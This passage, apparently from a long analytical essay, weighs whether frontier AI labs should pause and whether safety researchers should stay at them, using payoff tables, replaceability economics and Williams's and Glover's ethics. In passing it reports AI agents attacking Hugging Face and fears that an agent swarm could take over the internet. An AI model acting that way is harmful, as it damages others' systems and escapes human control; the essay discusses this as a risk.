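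A law would remove the need for a private agreement, although it could still burden newcomers. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei says that regulation is the most effective way to control the pace of American labs, because it reaches those that won't cooperate voluntarily. The same remedy follows from Carlsmith's table. In November, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI improves itself and on the speed of frontier development as a whole. The same day, OpenAI proposed a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The ceiling would rise as safety methods improve. UA.News notes that OpenAI did not say what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

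By the end of November, the two leading labs were each holding something back and asking for common rules. This was compatible with the January essay, which called for industry standards and regulation to manage the race between companies in democracies. But a joint slowdown also requires each company to know that the others will keep to it, and two companies acting in parallel can't give each other that assurance.

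### A halt that governments enforce

Governments have been much less receptive than the labs. Within three days of the September essay, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", and he later said the United States would not put on the brakes. The New Indian Express also quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". China's reaction was hostile too. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

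Still, the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue about advanced AI. Neither step limits what anyone may build, so an enforced halt remains untested.

Amodei's September essay set out four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Two months later he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. A treaty that bound China would address only the first. Carlsmith would support such a treaty because he doesn't think the benefits are worth the present risk. An insider who objects only that a halt is unrealistic should therefore say whether they would want one if it were realistic.

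Verification is probably the hardest practical problem. The New Indian Express recalls that the 1963 treaty against nuclear testing banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Amodei models his speed limit on self-improving AI on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

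The newspaper also describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one outcome, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up, which is roughly the danger Amodei describes. According to the newspaper, the model suggests that a laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not when its supply of chips is cut. If that is right, sharing evidence of danger with Beijing may do more to bring about a treaty than export controls, although the controls could still gain time if there is no treaty.

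Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the most direct answer to the objection that a halt is unrealistic. He thinks reducing the risk to a very small level would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

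In the payoff table, this means accepting the outcome of pausing alone for a while to find out whether China will pause too. The one-shot game exaggerates the danger, because the United States can start again if it finds that China is still racing. America would still lose some of its lead, and the plan needs a president willing to accept that.

### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei attributes his change of position to events. He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, and he compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He also cited two developments since the summer of 2026: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents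 had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the internet.

This fits what he wrote in January about waiting for stronger evidence. He said what would change his mind about whether a slowdown was worth having, and it then changed his mind.

His earlier claim that a slowdown was impossible needs a different explanation. China had not stopped by September, and the capital at stake had grown as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. The main change was among his rivals. OpenAI had already paused some of its training, and staff across the industry had signed the July letter. He may also have overestimated the obstacles all along. The steps Anthropic has taken so far are no larger than the slight moderation he allowed for in January. He called a substantial slowdown untenable, and only a slowdown of a year or more would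 show that he was wrong.

The July letter can't show that 1,100 people changed their minds. Carlsmith supported capability restraint before he joined Anthropic, and some signatories may have held similar views for years without a public occasion to express them.

### Whether calling a pause impossible makes it so

Critics reply that insiders help to make a pause impossible by calling it impossible. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation can change companies' incentives. The payoff table shows how this kind of prediction could fulfil itself. If a respected executive says that nobody will ever slow down, other labs will lower their estimate of *p*, the chance that a rival reciprocates, and they will race as predicted. Amodei would find it hard to dismiss this mechanism, because in January he called the belief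 that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling".

His own change of position is a rough test of the critics' claim that his earlier pessimism had been holding others back. When he said that labs should slow down, the leaders of three rival companies publicly agreed within two days, as the critics would expect. However, the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the whole industry, and OpenAI had paused some of its training nearly a month before the essay appeared, so the same events could have influenced all of them. The essay may have made it easier for other executives to say what they already thought, which would be a real effect but a smaller one than the critics claim.

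In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic's actions also influence its rivals. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts a good safety practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that a company racing to stay in front also encourages the others to race to superintelligence. Amodei partly concedes this, saying that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can set an example without leading, though less powerfully.

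The critics' reply is weaker when applied to governments. Amodei became more willing to slow down, but neither the American nor the Chinese government became more willing to halt, and Nvidia's chief executive, whose company sells the chips, rejected the idea. An American president who says that the winner takes everything gives Chinese leaders a better reason to expect a race than any lab executive could.

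## The objection that a departing safety researcher would be replaced by someone less careful

A single researcher can't end a race between companies or governments, but can stop working for one of the competitors. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and urged people at the labs to think about what they were doing. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him asking whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

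Safety staff reply that resigning would make things worse. An anonymous commenter on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* argues that if you turn down a job at an AI company, the likely alternative is that "someone works there who's less concerned with safety than you are". The next candidate probably cares less, because they accepted an offer that you refused on safety grounds. The commenter thinks this is reason enough to work on safety even at OpenAI, and more so at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

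The essay's author, whom another reader calls Bilal, was about to join a frontier lab's safety team. He worried that too many people who care about AI going well end up at the same few companies, but he would much rather have them there than "status-climbing individuals who care less about the mission".

The argument has four premises:

- The lab would fill the post.
- The new person would be less careful.
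- Care in that post changes how safe the lab's models are.
- The person who leaves could not do more good elsewhere.

### Counting what a replacement would do

The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, applied this reasoning to careers in general in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He imagines Sophie, who could save ten lives a week working for a charity in a poor country. Such jobs attract many applicants, so if Sophie turned hers down, the charity would hire someone else, who might save nine. Her counterfactual impact, the difference made by her taking the job, would then be one life a week.

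MacAskill reasons the same way about jobs that do harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company so that she can give away most of her salary. She makes people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than it would with her replacement. Since she cares about the climate and the typical applicant doesn't, it might emit less. In the commenter's argument about AI companies, safety work takes the place of donations.

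Let *a* be the effect a researcher has in a post, *r* the effect a replacement would have, *q* the probability that the lab fills the post, and *b* the value of the best work the researcher could do outside. Then:

Net effect of taking the post = *a* − *q* × *r* − *b*

Someone already in the job can use the same formula to work out the value of staying. The table uses invented numbers to apply it to one job that does good and one that does harm.

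| Post | *a* | *r* | *b* | *q* | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Beneficial | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| Harmful | −5 | −8 | 4 | 0.9 | −1.8 |
| Harmful | −5 | −8 | 4 | 0.5 | −5 |

If a safety researcher's job does good, staying matters more when the lab is less likely to find a replacement. A researcher who is sure their work does good therefore doesn't need to claim that the lab would replace them. That claim weakens their case for staying, because it means some of the good would happen without them.

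The claim is useful only for the harmful post. At *q* = 0.9, a replacement would do 7.2 units of harm on average and the researcher would do 5, so taking the post prevents 2.2 units of harm. The researcher should still work elsewhere, because they could do 4 units of good outside. At *q* = 0.5, a replacement's expected harm falls to 4 units, so taking the post adds 1 unit of harm, even before counting the good the researcher could do outside.

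A high *q* therefore reduces both a researcher's responsibility for harm and their credit for good work. Suppose a researcher does 10 units of good by making models safer and 5 of harm by helping the company race, and a replacement would do the same. At *q* = 0.9, the researcher is responsible for only half a unit of extra harm and one unit of extra good. A researcher who argues that the company would have raced just as fast without them can't also claim full credit for their safety work.

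An insider can answer this by arguing that the replacement would be just as useful to the company but worse at making its models safe. If the replacement did 6 units of good and the same 5 of harm, *r* would be 1 and *a* would be 5. At *q* = 0.9 the researcher then adds 4.1, slightly more than the outside work is worth. The objection can succeed in this form, but only if the replacement would be much less careful and the researcher has no much more valuable work to do elsewhere.

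Critics and insiders also disagree about whether safety posts do any good. Remmelt Ellen thinks technical safety research is net harmful because it helps labs sell and defend their products, so he would put most of these posts in the lower half of the table. He and an insider could agree about how easily a lab replaces people but disagree about whether someone should resign.

It is also risky to assume that the replacement in a harmful post would do more damage. A lab hires the applicant it thinks will do the job best, and if the harm comes from making AI more powerful, a better engineer does more of it. With the numbers swapped, so that *a* is −8 and *r* is −5, the net effect is −7.5 at *q* = 0.9. A lab researcher who trains powerful models as well as they can is unlike MacAskill's example, Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and deliberately made them less efficient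 than another manager would have.

### Who fills an empty post

80,000 Hours once gave replaceability a prominent place in its career advice. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) admits that the organisation, in its early days, sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero. The organisation also used the idea to partly defend taking harmful jobs. It apologised, partly because some readers may have avoided useful jobs, believing that someone else would do them just as well.

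80,000 Hours now warns against ignoring either the harm or the good that a person does directly. Both may matter less if someone else would otherwise have done the job, but nobody knows by how much, and half of a large harm is still large. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary, or its second choice might be much worse than its first.

Basic economics explains why *q* is rarely 0 or 1. When one worker withdraws from a market, wages rise very slightly, so employers cut some posts and other people offer to work. The split depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which employers cut posts when wages rise by 1%, and the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows. For each worker who withdraws, employment falls by the demand elasticity divided by the sum of the two.

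In a market with 1,000 posts, a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 1.5, wages have to rise by 0.05% to rebalance the market after one person leaves. At that wage, employers want a quarter of a post fewer, and three quarters of a worker comes in from elsewhere. If 1,000 people left a much larger market with the same elasticities, about 750 would be replaced and 250 posts would disappear, so *q* is 0.75.

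80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses this model to estimate how many jobs a person adds by entering a field. If supply and demand are equally elastic, the person adds half a job. The figure is close to zero where a licensing body fixes the number of places, as in British medical schools. It is below a half in banking, where workers can easily move to another industry, and perhaps between a half and one in the charity sector, where people strongly prefer to stay. It approaches one for a small, specialised employer that can't find enough suitable people. The same reasoning in reverse gives the number of jobs lost when someone leaves.

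These are rough guesses, because economists have few good estimates of elasticities for particular industries. Commenting on Kuhn in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours gave a range of 0.2 to 0.8 jobs. That would also put *q* between 0.2 and 0.8. The upper end of that range covers both rows for the beneficial post, but the range excludes the 0.9 that made the harmful post look defensible.

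Kuhn thinks the chance of a replacement is often lower still, because some firms hire everyone who meets their standard instead of filling a fixed number of places. His example is the trading firm Jane Street, which simply has one employee fewer when someone leaves. Paul Christiano replied that the standard itself depends on how crowded the industry is. If people leave, firms lower it slightly and hire someone they would previously have turned down, so the result is much closer to the ordinary model.

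Lab safety teams have some features of both kinds of employer. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* says that many more people want to join these teams than the labs can hire, and that the field is short of talent. Both can be true if few applicants are good enough. A lab could then fill a junior post quickly but struggle to replace someone who runs a large research programme. Labs also pay very high salaries, and would have less reason to if the next applicant were nearly as good.

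A lab can also fill a post from within, much as Anthropic moved staff into security during its training delay. This keeps the work going but takes people away from their previous work. If the lab instead hires from an independent safety group, that group loses someone too.

This side effect can strengthen the case for taking a good job. 80,000 Hours points out that the applicant you beat is free to work somewhere else. In the first row of the table, suppose that applicant would do outside work worth 3. Taking the post frees them to do it in the 80% of cases where they would otherwise have been hired. This adds 2.4, raising the net effect from 1.2 to 3.6.

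If a lab takes three months to replace a safety researcher in a year when it trains several new models, it still loses a quarter of that year's work from the post. A researcher who resigns in the middle of a project probably sets the lab back more than an applicant who never joined.

An employee who says that someone less careful would replace them, but has never asked their company about it, is guessing. 80,000 Hours suggests that job applicants ask a prospective employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. Safety researchers could similarly ask their managers how many serious candidates applied for the last vacancy and how far the second choice fell short of the first.

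### How careful the next person is

The commenter on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* has a good reason to expect the replacement to be less careful. Someone who refuses a job because the company is dangerous is probably more worried about danger than someone who accepts it. The gap could be large if the second candidate was more skilled and came second because they were less motivated.

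But the person who accepts the job may be less careful than the person who refuses it and still be very careful. People who apply to safety teams are not a random sample of engineers. Bilal complains that a whole generation of talented people who care about making AI go well is heading for the labs. If he is right, the next person on the list probably cares about it too. He also admits that the next best hire may not be much worse than he is.

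The strength of the objection also depends on the company. In his resignation post, which Nolan quotes, Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks well. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that people in AI companies are more concerned the more senior they are. On these accounts, a researcher who leaves Anthropic is more likely to have a worried successor than one who leaves OpenAI, so the objection is weaker at Anthropic, which has the stronger reputation for safety.

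The departures from OpenAI in 2024 are a partial test of this objection. Many safety-focused employees, some very senior, left that spring after losing confidence that the leadership would prioritize safety enough. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's Superalignment team, resigned in May. OpenAI had created the team less than a year earlier to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Within days of the resignations, it disbanded the team and moved the remaining members into other research groups.

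John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over alignment research. In August he left too, for Anthropic, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. Leike had already joined Anthropic to do similar work, and Sutskever had founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence.

Schulman doesn't look like the careless successor that the objection predicts, since he cared enough about alignment to change companies for it. The more serious loss was the team. OpenAI gave its leaders' authority to someone else but did not replace the group, so comparing individual researchers isn't enough to describe the result. It is also unclear how much of this the resignations caused. Leike said as he left that his team had been struggling to get computing power, which suggests that OpenAI's priorities had already shifted.

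Coxon's case is less relevant to safety posts, because he didn't have one. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an interview by the news agency AFP, describes his work as pre-training. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he told his managers about his worries and considered moving to a safety role before deciding to leave. A former colleague, Will DePue, called him a "normal researcher".

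If DePue is right, Anthropic could probably find someone to do Coxon's old job about equally well. If *a* and *r* are both −5 and *q* is 0.9, his staying would have added half a unit of harm. Leaving would then have done little to slow the company, and a replacement who worried less about extinction would have had few chances to make the models more dangerous as a result. Nearly all the consequences of his decision would come from what he did afterwards.

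None of the reports on his resignation names a successor, and labs do not publish comparisons of departing safety staff with their replacements. Outsiders can sometimes see that a team has closed or that a well-known researcher has joined a rival, but not whether a new employee notices fewer problems, objects less often in meetings or gives up sooner when a manager disagrees. Even a lab would find these differences hard to measure, because it can't observe what the previous employee would have done in the same situation.

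The claim that a successor will be less careful is therefore a plausible guess about who would apply, but very little evidence supports it. A critic who tells safety staff to leave is making the opposite guess, and would be wrong if the next person lacked the judgement to recognise a dangerous test result.

The guess is more pessimistic if many people leave at once. The commenter worries about "evaporative cooling", in which the most concerned employees leave first and the remaining staff are less concerned on average. A lab that loses one person can hire the best applicant it rejected last time, but if it loses fifty, it has to go much further down the list, and some careful applicants will stay away because they know why the others left.

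Advice addressed to everyone, like Holly Elmore's call for lab staff to quit, therefore needs a different calculation from advice to one person. If everyone followed it, replacements would probably be worse, but the lab would have trouble replacing so many people. Whether that made the world safer would depend on whether the lab slowed down or carried on with fewer precautions. The formula isn't enough to determine this, because *q* and *r* both change with the number of people leaving.

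### What one careful person can change

If Elmore is right that one recruit cannot influence a large company, the effects of a safety researcher (*a*) and a less careful replacement (*r*) are both close to zero, so the researcher can't justify staying by pointing to who would come next. But if she is right, resigning would also do less good, unless it had some effect outside the company.

It is hard to judge safety staff's influence from their job titles. Even Shah, who heads a team, can only advise against a launch. In other posts, whether a safeguard gets into the product at all can depend on how careful the person is. At Anthropic, the classifiers against jailbreaks depended on staff getting other teams to cooperate, and a less committed person might have let a busy product team put the work off.

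How safety efforts fit together also matters. In the discussion of *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, a commenter distinguishes an "O-ring" process from a "swiss-cheese" process. In an O-ring process, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one weak part can ruin everything, so a careful researcher achieves little while a colleague's part is bad. A swiss-cheese process has several layers of protection, each with holes, and a problem gets through only when the holes line up. One person can then reduce the risk by improving a single layer.

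Filters, monitoring and tests for misuse are layers of protection, each of which misses some dangerous requests. Suppose a request has to get past three independent safeguards that each miss 10% of cases. One dangerous request in 1,000 gets through. If a less careful person takes over one safeguard and it starts missing 20%, the number doubles to two in 1,000. In this example, one employee makes a large difference, which supports the objection.

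Aligning a superintelligence may be more like the O-ring. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company doesn't yet have a plan for this and isn't clearly on track to get one. Marks said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". If alignment requires a method that nobody has yet, replacing a careful researcher with a slightly less careful one may change little. It would matter more if the researcher who left would have found that method.

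A researcher's influence can also change over time. The commenter on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* says that colleagues at a lab will certainly weaken a newcomer's concern about catastrophe, because people are so susceptible to their peers. The commenter still thinks this is worthwhile, because the newcomer will make those colleagues a little more concerned. But a newcomer is one person among hundreds or thousands, so the company probably influences them more than they influence any one colleague. An *a* that starts at 10 may not still be 10 in three years.

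Employees have more power when they act together. Bilal credits staff support with keeping Sam Altman in charge of OpenAI after its board tried to remove him in 2023. A lab can replace one researcher in a few months, but it can't easily replace most of its staff. Safety researchers who stay and are willing to act together may therefore have influence that they would lose by leaving one at a time.

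### What leavers do next

Several former lab researchers have since done work that the labs could not easily do themselves. A commenter on *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* lists three. Beth Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before founding METR. Geoffrey Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Christiano left OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and later led AI safety at the UK institute's American counterpart.

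The commenter chose the people on such a list to show that working at a lab need not ruin a person's reputation. They are unusually successful, so they don't show what a typical person achieves after leaving, but they are evidence against assuming that *b* is always small. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, for example, was valuable partly because it did not come from OpenAI.

Bilal points out that most promising approaches to AI safety began outside the frontier labs, which adopted them once they showed promise. His most recent example is control, which Redwood Research pioneered and Shah plans to rely on for Gemini. A researcher who left to develop the next such idea might do more for a lab's safety than one who stayed, but would also have to persuade busy people inside the lab to adopt it. Bilal counts the shorter route from research to product inside a lab as a reason to join one.

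Mark Xu, who wrote *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, thinks the choice between a frontier lab and an outside organisation probably matters more than the choice between two labs. But he argues that Anthropic's stronger safety culture may attract too many researchers, given that Google DeepMind has the people and computers to build the smartest models. For someone at Anthropic, *b* could therefore be the value of a safety job at a competitor. Another commenter doubted that moving to DeepMind would be an improvement, because its size makes it harder to influence.

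The commenter who worried about less careful successors argues that funding for safety research is scarce, so if you leave a lab and win a grant, someone else probably goes without. The value of a replacement's work should therefore be deducted from the value of outside work, as it is for the lab post. If your outside work is worth 10, and there is an 80% chance that someone else would have filled the position and done work worth 7.5, your net contribution is 4, the figure in the table. Someone who deducts a replacement's work at the lab but not at the non-profit will be too quick to leave.

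Replaceability reduces a person's impact less when few others would do the same work. MacAskill used this point to argue for high-earning careers, because a charity can replace a worker who leaves, but a generous banker's replacement will probably keep the money. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about journalists who write about neglected subjects. A former insider's public warning may also be hard to replace, because it depends on what that person saw and gave up.

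Coxon's warning had an effect that no pre-training researcher could have had by staying quietly at work. His resignation post drew over 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, then publicly confirmed some of what he had said. He was also due to testify at a New York City Council hearing on AI in October, at the request of the council's speaker.

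It is unclear how much safer any of this made the world. Public attention does not in itself change the law, and according to Nolan, more than 1,300 lab employees had already signed the July letter about slowing down. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, so his warning was mostly about where the race would lead. Hubinger and Marks showed that employees can say alarming things in public without resigning, though both were responding to someone who had resigned.

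By November, Coxon planned to join a non-profit, perhaps to do safety research. But he told AFP, in the interview The Standard carried, that there was probably not enough time for research and that only political action would slow the companies down. He has also promised to give the value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations. Someone else in his old job might have kept the money, as MacAskill assumes in his argument, but Coxon could make the gift only because he had worked at OpenAI.

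His platform also came from the two jobs. Few people would have noticed if he had turned them down, since a rejected offer rarely makes the news. He could do good by leaving only because he had spent years helping to build the systems he was warning about, and any harm he did in those years must be weighed against that good. A researcher deciding whether to join can't count on a public resignation to make up for such harm, especially if many others have resigned in the meantime and the public has stopped paying attention.

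## Whether being replaceable excuses taking part

Suppose a lab would fill every vacancy with someone less careful. A safety researcher who stays may then leave the world a little better off than one who resigns, but it doesn't follow that staying is permissible. If a gang has a second getaway driver waiting, the first is still complicit in the robbery, which means he shares responsibility for a wrong he contributed to, even though he isn't the main wrongdoer. Being replaceable reduces the difference he makes, but philosophers disagree about whether it also reduces his guilt. A well-known case in that dispute concerns a job in a weapons laboratory.

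### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams imagined a chemist named George in *A critique of utilitarianism*, his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job researching chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue whatever George does, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably push the work along faster. He admits that this man's zeal alarms him, which is partly why he wants George to take the job.

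Williams used the case of George, who is offered a job in weapons research, to argue against utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and would think the answer obvious, since his family would gain and the research would go more slowly than if someone else took it. Lab staff make much the same argument when they say that someone less careful would replace them.

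Williams thinks this answer is wrong. He objects first to what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He illustrates it with a second case, in which Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Williams accepts that the deaths would be an outcome of Jim's refusal, but denies that Jim would have made Pedro shoot, because Pedro has intentions of his own. He adds that the captain would be lying if he said Jim's refusal left him no alternative.

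When a careful researcher resigns and the lab hires a careless one, the lab's managers are responsible for that choice, not the researcher who left. They could have kept looking or left the post empty.

Williams's other objection concerns integrity. People build their lives around commitments, and one of his examples is the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. A utilitarian George would have to treat that commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, and drop it whenever other people's plans meant that dropping it would produce more satisfaction overall. What George did with his life would then depend on his rival's enthusiasm for weapons. Williams calls this an attack on a person's integrity "in the most literal sense", because it separates his actions from his convictions.

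Williams supposes that Jim probably should shoot, so he doesn't claim that integrity always outweighs the consequences. But he thinks Jim can't find out what to do by asking only the utilitarian's questions. He suggests it may matter that the captives are real people standing in front of Jim, not hypothetical or future ones. In a lab researcher's case, far more lives could be at stake, but the victims are hypothetical. And unlike Jim, who knows what Pedro will do, the researcher can only guess what a successor would do.

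### The consequentialist answer

Jonathan Glover replied to Williams in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He begins with a scientist who makes George's excuse. Glover observes that if the excuse is good, a hired killer or a torturer in the South African police could use it too, because someone will always take those jobs. Most people wouldn't accept it from them. But Glover defends consequentialism, the view that the results of an act determine whether it is right, so he can't dismiss the excuse just because it sounds bad. He has to find results that the scientist has left out.

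Glover finds several reasons to refuse weapons work even if someone else would take the job. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research. Taking the job makes weapons work slightly more respectable among colleagues who value the scientist's opinion, and refusing on principle makes it slightly less so. A rival who was turned away would probably just complain about the shortage of jobs. Someone who refuses can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. And a scientist who takes the job in order to do it slowly must keep up a pretence for years, which Glover doubts people can confine to one part of their lives.

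Williams had already argued that George isn't prominent enough for his example to influence anyone much. Glover partly concedes this, granting that an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work might be right to accept the job. So for a consequentialist, the excuse sometimes succeeds. Few researchers who quit will reach as many people as Jacob Coxon did.

Glover is harder on the appeal to integrity. He discusses it as the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Russian novelist, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person refuses to take part in lies, even if lies come to rule the world. Glover objects that people who live by this principle avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer for it. If Jim said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would think a good character trait had too strong a hold on him. He has no such sympathy for a Jim who says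 he has read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and must therefore preserve his integrity, even though nineteen people will die. Glover thinks people admire those who refuse to take part and wrongly conclude that the refusal must be right.

Williams had already objected that calling Jim squeamish treats his reluctance as an unpleasant feeling, when Jim experiences it as a judgement that shooting would be wrong. Glover answers that people can examine such judgements and find that some don't fit with the rest. Someone who is revolted by animal experiments may consider how important they are to medicine and decide, without losing their integrity, that their first reaction was exaggerated.

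This is a good answer to someone who hasn't thought the matter through. It is less useful against a researcher who has and still believes nobody should be building superintelligence. Glover can tell that researcher that refusing has drawbacks, but he can't call the conviction a leftover feeling.

### A hundredth of the harm

Employees of a large company can make the related excuse that their own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers this with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later they want to do it again but have moral doubts. Then they realize that each plate holds a hundred beans and nobody would notice the loss of one, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers again lose all 10,000 beans, but every bandit can now say that he did no noticeable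 harm to anyone.

Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it. If a hundred similar acts together do noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it. He contrasts this with an election, where a vote that doesn't change the winner may have no effect.

Human extinction looks more like the election, because it either happens or doesn't. But its probability can rise by small amounts, and each person who builds AI can add to it. Suppose 1,000 researchers together raise the chance of extinction by one percentage point. An equal share is a thousandth of a point, which amounts to 80,000 expected deaths with eight billion people alive. If 1,000 safety researchers together lower the chance by a point, each can claim credit by the same arithmetic.

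Glover's principle deals with small contributions, not replaceable ones. If a 101st bandit waits outside the village to take the place of anyone who stays at home, the villagers lose every bean whether or not any particular bandit turns up. Each of the hundred can truthfully say that he made no difference, yet together they ate all the villagers' food. A consequentialist who assesses the bandits one at a time can object only to side effects, whereas someone who calls each bandit complicit is judging his part in what the group did.

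### Carlsmith's default

Carlsmith discusses these questions mostly in the footnotes to his announcement that he was joining Anthropic. He writes that someone who joins an institution should expect, to a first approximation, to multiply whatever it is already doing, so if the institution does more harm than good, a new employee will by default do the same.

Carlsmith thinks the good done by a person's own work can outweigh the harm they do by making the lab more effective. Suppose a lab does 100 units of net harm, and each new employee makes it 0.1% more effective at everything it does. Each one then adds 0.1 units of harm. A safety researcher whose own work prevents 0.3 units reduces harm by 0.2 on net, while one whose work prevents only 0.05 adds 0.05. These figures ignore who would otherwise have had the job. Carlsmith warns that anyone who claims to be an exception has to examine their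 particular case and correct for bias and uncertainty. This matters because almost everyone who takes such a job will believe that their own work reduces harm.

Even if the calculation favors taking part, Carlsmith still asks whether it is permissible, which is Williams's question, and whether people should take account of others who are reasoning as they are. He doesn't try to settle either question. He relies on a "reasonably strong intuition" that some people he knows at AI companies are right to be there, and he mentions Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic. This won't persuade critics who have the opposite intuition. But he concludes only that showing a company to be harmful on balance isn't enough to show that nobody should work there.

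### When everyone says "someone else would"

A hypothetical lab has 100 jobs, all of them harmful. It offers them to 100 researchers who have misgivings, and it has 20 other qualified candidates without misgivings in reserve. Whoever takes a job does one unit of harm. Each of the 100 researchers would also do 0.3 units of good by giving away part of the salary, which the reserve candidates would keep.

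| Researchers who refuse | Posts still filled | Harm avoided | Good given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| 29 | 91 | 9 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 30 |

Each researcher assumes the others will accept, and correctly concludes that someone else would do the job if they refused. Refusing would only lose the donation, so all 100 accept. But if all of them had refused, the lab could have filled only 20 posts, and most of the jobs would have gone undone.

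Glover doesn't think it helps to give the obvious response and ask what would happen if everyone did the same. He cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a proper description of an act must include every fact that affects its results. The researcher then has to ask what would happen if everyone accepted a job that someone else would otherwise take, and the answer is the same as before. Leaving out facts about what others will do can be disastrous. A country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed because no other country disarmed.

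Carlsmith mentions theories of rational choice that offer a middle position between these. Under such theories, people should consider how their own choice correlates with the choices of others, even when neither influences the other. Two students who learned arithmetic from the same teacher will probably get the same answer to a sum without conferring. Likewise, if a researcher's values and evidence lead them to accept, similar researchers will probably accept too. On this view, each should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons alike. In another version, people should follow the policy they would have chosen before learning their own position.

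The group includes only people who reason alike. It leaves out the 20 reserves, just as Carlsmith leaves out companies that would race regardless of what others did. In the example, refusing is better if the group has at least 29 members, because the reserves would fill the first 20 vacancies.

A sceptic can object that real groups of this kind are tiny, because people differ in how much risk they will accept, how much money they need and how dangerous they think AI is. Two people may also give the same argument but act on different motives. Safety researchers read the same forums and repeat the same argument about replacement, which suggests that their choices are more alike than most people's, but nobody knows whether they are alike enough to overcome this objection.

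The calculation also works in reverse. If the jobs do good, and 100 people each turn one down because someone else would take it, 80 useful jobs go undone. So reasoning about the group doesn't by itself show that safety researchers should leave. It does give them more reason to worry about all choosing the same employer. Carlsmith accepts that safety-minded people at Anthropic may fall into groupthink or become less willing to criticize the company. He says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to the concentration of such people there.

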